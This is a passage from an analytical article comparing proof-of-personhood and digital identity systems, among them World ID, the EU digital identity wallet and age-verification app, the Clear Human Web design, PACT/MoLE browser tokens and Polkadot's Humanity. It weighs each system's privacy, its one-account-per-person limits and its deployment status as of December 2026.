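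In Kenya, two advocacy groups took World to the High Court and won after two years. CoinGeek's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease biometric data collection* reports that the court ordered World to delete its data, stop processing biometrics and stop using tokens to persuade people to consent. The last order threatens how World grows, because it attracts people to its scanners by giving them cryptocurrency.

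Deletion also weakens the credential limit. The Thai order covers a number of records equal to about 7% of the people World had verified as of April 2026. If World erases those records, it can't recognise the same people when they visit an Orb in another country. Each of them could then hold two credentials, unless World also cancels the old one.

Splitting the codes makes them much harder to steal, but it may not satisfy the law. According to Coinlive, authorities in parts of Europe have ruled that even anonymised iris codes are personal data. If the same applies to split codes, people may be able to have theirs erased on request, which would have the same effect on the credential limit.

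### Which countries have an EU wallet

An EU regulation of 2024 requires every member state to offer its residents at least one free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, two years after the first detailed rules took effect. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page by Estonia's state information authority (RIA), says that nobody has to use one.

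Most countries will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, an online tracker, also listed three countries with wallets in production on 26 October (Denmark, France and Italy). All three still had to complete formal notification to the EU. Denmark's AltID app could check age and identity but lacked some of the functions required of an EU wallet.

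Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, said on 2 December that practically no country would launch its EU digital identity wallet on time. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), he now expects Latvia's wallet in the first half of 2027 and said the European Commission was still working out how to certify wallets. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, nine days after the deadline. In December, Sweden will put a first version on a test platform for issuers and services to try.

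These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because people in three countries can install an app that their government intends to be its EU wallet, but certification has lagged behind. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as writing that no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026.

Counting users of existing national services as EU wallet users overstates how widespread the wallet is. Poland's mObywatel app has nearly 10 million users and Italy's SPID login has 41.5 million, but those people don't necessarily have an EU wallet.

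### What the wallet can prove

Each wallet holds a set of person identification data, a state-signed file with basic details such as the owner's name and date of birth. EU rules require this set to be unique within the member state, so governments would do the hardest part of enrolment, checking whether an applicant has already enrolled. Someone entitled to identity data from two states could still have two sets. *Clear Human Web* cites a Commission discussion paper which accepts that having this data would be enough to show that a user is human, provided that a rate limit prevents reuse.

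A service can ask the EU digital identity wallet for a person's ID file without any of the details in it, but the wallet still sends the file's signature and public key, which work like a serial number, as they do in any ordinary digital ID. Single-use copies help only if the state keeps no record of them. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn the safeguards aren't ready and the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The technical evidence supports these warnings for the first version of the wallet.

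Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the signature and the key. The Commission has published two specifications for them, one of which uses Frigo and shelat's method. Wallets don't have to support these proofs, and the published version of that method reveals at least one personal detail. The core library of the EU's reference software, which member states can build on, includes the method as an option. Its documentation describes using the method when someone shows a wallet in person, but the method is switched off in the reference app.

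Registration is another hurdle. From 24 December 2026, every service that asks a wallet for anything must register and hold a certificate that identifies it. The rule should make it harder for dishonest websites to collect people's identity data, but it would also apply to a volunteer who runs a small forum and only wants to know that each member is a person.

Even a forum that registered couldn't enforce one account per person. EU rules require wallets to create a separate pseudonym for each service on request. But the current plan, based on the standard behind passkeys, lets people have several pseudonyms at one service and delete them at will, so a banned member could delete the old pseudonym, create another and return. The plan also doesn't tie a pseudonym to the identity data behind it. Limiting the number of pseudonyms in each wallet wouldn't be enough, because a person can have more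 than one wallet and each wallet makes its own pseudonyms.

For now, a service could count people by the unchanging signatures on their identity files. But those signatures also make people traceable, and the method would fail once wallets began showing a different copy of the file each time. That change would improve privacy but make counting harder, unless the EU also fixed the pseudonyms.

To counter troll farms, the Commission has discussed limiting each person to a set number of pseudonyms for a given purpose. The wallet's designers have kept this as a requirement and think it will be necessary in the long run, but the current plan doesn't support it. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat have shown how to do it cryptographically for the EU wallet, so the delay comes from standards and software, not the mathematics.

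### The EU's age-checking app

Among working systems, the EU's age-verification app comes closest to turning official identity into proof that an ordinary website can accept. A provider establishes once that a person is old enough, then sends the person's phone a batch of signed statements confirming it. The phone shows each statement to only one website. The website checks the signature against a list of trusted providers, without contacting the provider or registering with anyone. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year.

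*Clear Human Web* treats this as a useful precedent because it means the EU already accepts proofs of this kind on unregistered websites. However, the provider has seen every statement it issued, so it could help a website identify a visitor. The specification recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which would prevent this, but EFF found that the app began rolling out before they were enabled for general use.

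The age-verification app also doesn't prevent one person from posing as several. If a phone received thirty statements that its owner is an adult, the owner could open thirty accounts at a forum, and each would appear to belong to a different adult. The app doesn't prevent this because a website that checks ages doesn't need to know whether the same adult visits twice. The app would also reject children, even though they are people.

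### Clear Human Web

*Clear Human Web*, a design by the independent researcher Lorenzo Porcelli, would extend this approach from age to personhood. It uses the first EU wallets as they are and keeps their traceable signatures away from websites:

1. At the start of each period, the person's browser asks an issuer for tokens. The issuer asks the wallet for the identity file, without any details, and for a pseudonym.
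2. The issuer checks that the file is valid and signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them. It records only the pseudonym and how often that pseudonym has collected tokens.
3. When the person visits a website, software in front of the site asks for a token from an issuer on a public list.
4. The browser hands over a token. The software checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has used the token there before, and lets the visitor read for a limited time.
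5. At the end of the period the issuer changes its signing key, and unused tokens expire.

The issuer learns that somebody with a valid identity file has collected tokens, but not where that person uses them. A state that ran the issuer, or obtained its records, could work out who holds tokens. A website learns only that an issuer it trusts has vouched for the visitor. Porcelli interprets the rules to mean that websites wouldn't have to register with the EU, and the age app's specification supports this interpretation.

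This would work quite well against anonymous crawlers but badly in an online poll. Someone who visits ten websites a day would need about 300 tokens a month, but could spend all 300 on one website and appear there as 300 visitors. The issuer can't prevent this because it doesn't see where people spend their tokens. If it issued only one token a month, an honest person could visit only one site.

For crawlers, the limit on pages matters more than the number of visits. If each visit lasts an hour and the website allows ten pages a minute, a person with 300 tokens can fetch at most 300 × 60 × 10 = 180,000 pages a month from that site. That is plenty for one person's AI assistant, but a company copying a hundred million pages in a month would need the tokens of more than 500 people. These limits apply to each pseudonym, so today's wallets would let a person get more tokens by creating another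 one.

Tokens that browsers collect in advance aren't tied to a particular website, so a dishonest site could take a visitor's token and use it to enter another site. The browser could request a token that works on only one site, but it would have to do so during the visit, so the issuer would learn when the visit took place.

A state could also stop someone from getting new tokens by cancelling their identity file, though tokens they had already collected would keep working until the end of the period. People without an EU identity file, including most residents of other countries, couldn't take part.

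The design also covers publishers. An issuer would sign a site's domain name without seeing it, and readers' browsers would show a badge meaning that a person vouches for the site. The badge wouldn't identify that person, who could still fill the site with machine-written text.

Porcelli describes a better version that would meet both requirements in full. The wallet would make a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid identity file and attach a pseudonym specific to the website and the period. Each person would then count once at each site without a token issuer, and Tor would hide their network address. Everything this version adds except Tor would be built into the wallet, so websites that had adopted the token version wouldn't need to change. Neither version has been built, and even the simpler one has to wait for the wallets and for an organisation willing to issue the tokens.

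### Credentials built into browsers

Browser makers have chosen a less demanding starting point. Mozilla's *PACT*, a technical post from June 2026, describes how people who use private windows, VPNs or tracking protection keep running into CAPTCHAs and block pages because websites suspect them of being bots. PACT would let these people show that they are probably legitimate without giving up their privacy.

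Under PACT, a website gives anonymous tokens to users it knows well, and their browsers show those tokens to other websites. Techzine's *Cloudflare and browsers launch PACT to against bot abuse* reports that Microsoft Edge, Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome are committed to supporting it. Because PACT would be built into those browsers, users wouldn't need a separate app, and few rivals could reach as many people.

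Techzine also writes that the tokens prove a human is behind a request, which overstates what they can do. They rely on things that are hard to collect in bulk, such as an established account, a subscription or a phone number, but a program can run a paid account. Someone with five old accounts might qualify five times, and a newcomer to the internet might not qualify at all. PACT would still make large numbers of fake visitors harder to create, because 10,000 of them would need 10,000 good accounts, but it doesn't limit each person to one account.

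The protocol behind PACT is MoLE ("Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements"). Its designers submitted drafts to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, in July 2026. To prevent repeat use, MoLE has each credential produce one number per period. *Clear Human Web* points out that this number is the same for every website. Two websites that received it could link their visitors, and if the system refused to accept it twice, people could visit only one website per period. A service-specific pseudonym would avoid both problems.

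The designers can still change this because the drafts are early and the IETF hasn't adopted them. MoLE can also accept a government-issued digital document in place of an account. If the designers added service-specific pseudonyms and used identity documents that governments issue once per person, PACT could become a convenient way to use real personhood credentials.

Apple and Cloudflare already use a simpler system. Since 2022, Apple has been able to vouch that a visitor is using a genuine iPhone or Mac, which lets the visitor skip a CAPTCHA. The system's tokens use blind signatures, which protect privacy well, but they don't show who is using the device or how many people are. One person with a hundred iPhones could therefore have Apple vouch for each of them.

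### Two smaller systems

The Canadian province of British Columbia checks a person's identity, then issues a Person Credential to an app called BC Wallet. The credential's format, AnonCreds, lets the phone prove that it has a valid signature without revealing the signature, which avoids the serial-number problem of the EU wallet. But AnonCreds doesn't give each holder a fixed pseudonym at each service, so a forum that asked for no personal details couldn't tell whether a visitor already had an account.

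Polkadot's Humanity uses cryptography to give each member one fixed pseudonym per service, and members can prove in about a tenth of a second that a pseudonym is valid. But it enrols people through a weekly gesture game, which is much less reliable than a government's enrolment, especially if AI avatars can learn to play it.

Polkadot's system also hides people in small groups. Thiolliere explains that the current version divides members into rings of up to 255, and each proof reveals the member's ring. If one member of a ring loses their status in the same week that one pseudonym stops working, an observer can guess that the pseudonym belonged to that member. Moving a returning member to another ring creates a similar problem, because anyone can check who belongs to both rings. The developers are exploring larger rings, and Polkadot is still testing the system.

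### The systems compared

In this table, "one per person" means that a service can hold each person to a single account.

| System | Root of trust | One per person? | Unlinkable? | Scale | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World ID (Proof of Human) | Iris scan by a private company | Yes, apart from sold IDs and scanning errors | Yes for the basic proof, apparently not for AgentKit | 17.9 million people in April 2026, by its own count | In use, but banned or suspended in several countries |
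| EU wallet | State identity records | No, because people can replace their pseudonyms | No, unless the wallet supports zero-knowledge proofs | Planned for all 27 member states | Three states had apps in October, and most will miss the deadline |
| EU age-verification app | Official proof of age | No | Between websites, but the provider could help trace people | Planned across the EU | Rolling out |
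| Clear Human Web | EU wallet | No in the first version, yes in the final one | Yes, apart from network addresses and timing | None | A design on paper |
| PACT and MoLE | Established accounts, subscriptions or phone numbers | No | Intended, but the draft needs service-specific pseudonyms | Support promised for three major browsers | Early drafts |
| Apple and Cloudflare's device tokens | Genuine Apple device | No | Yes | iPhones and Macs | In use |
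| British Columbia's Person Credential | Provincial identity check | No | Yes, if the holder reveals no personal details | One Canadian province | In use |
| Polkadot's Humanity | Weekly video game with other members | Yes, if the game keeps out fakes | Partly, because rings are small | Test participants | Under test |
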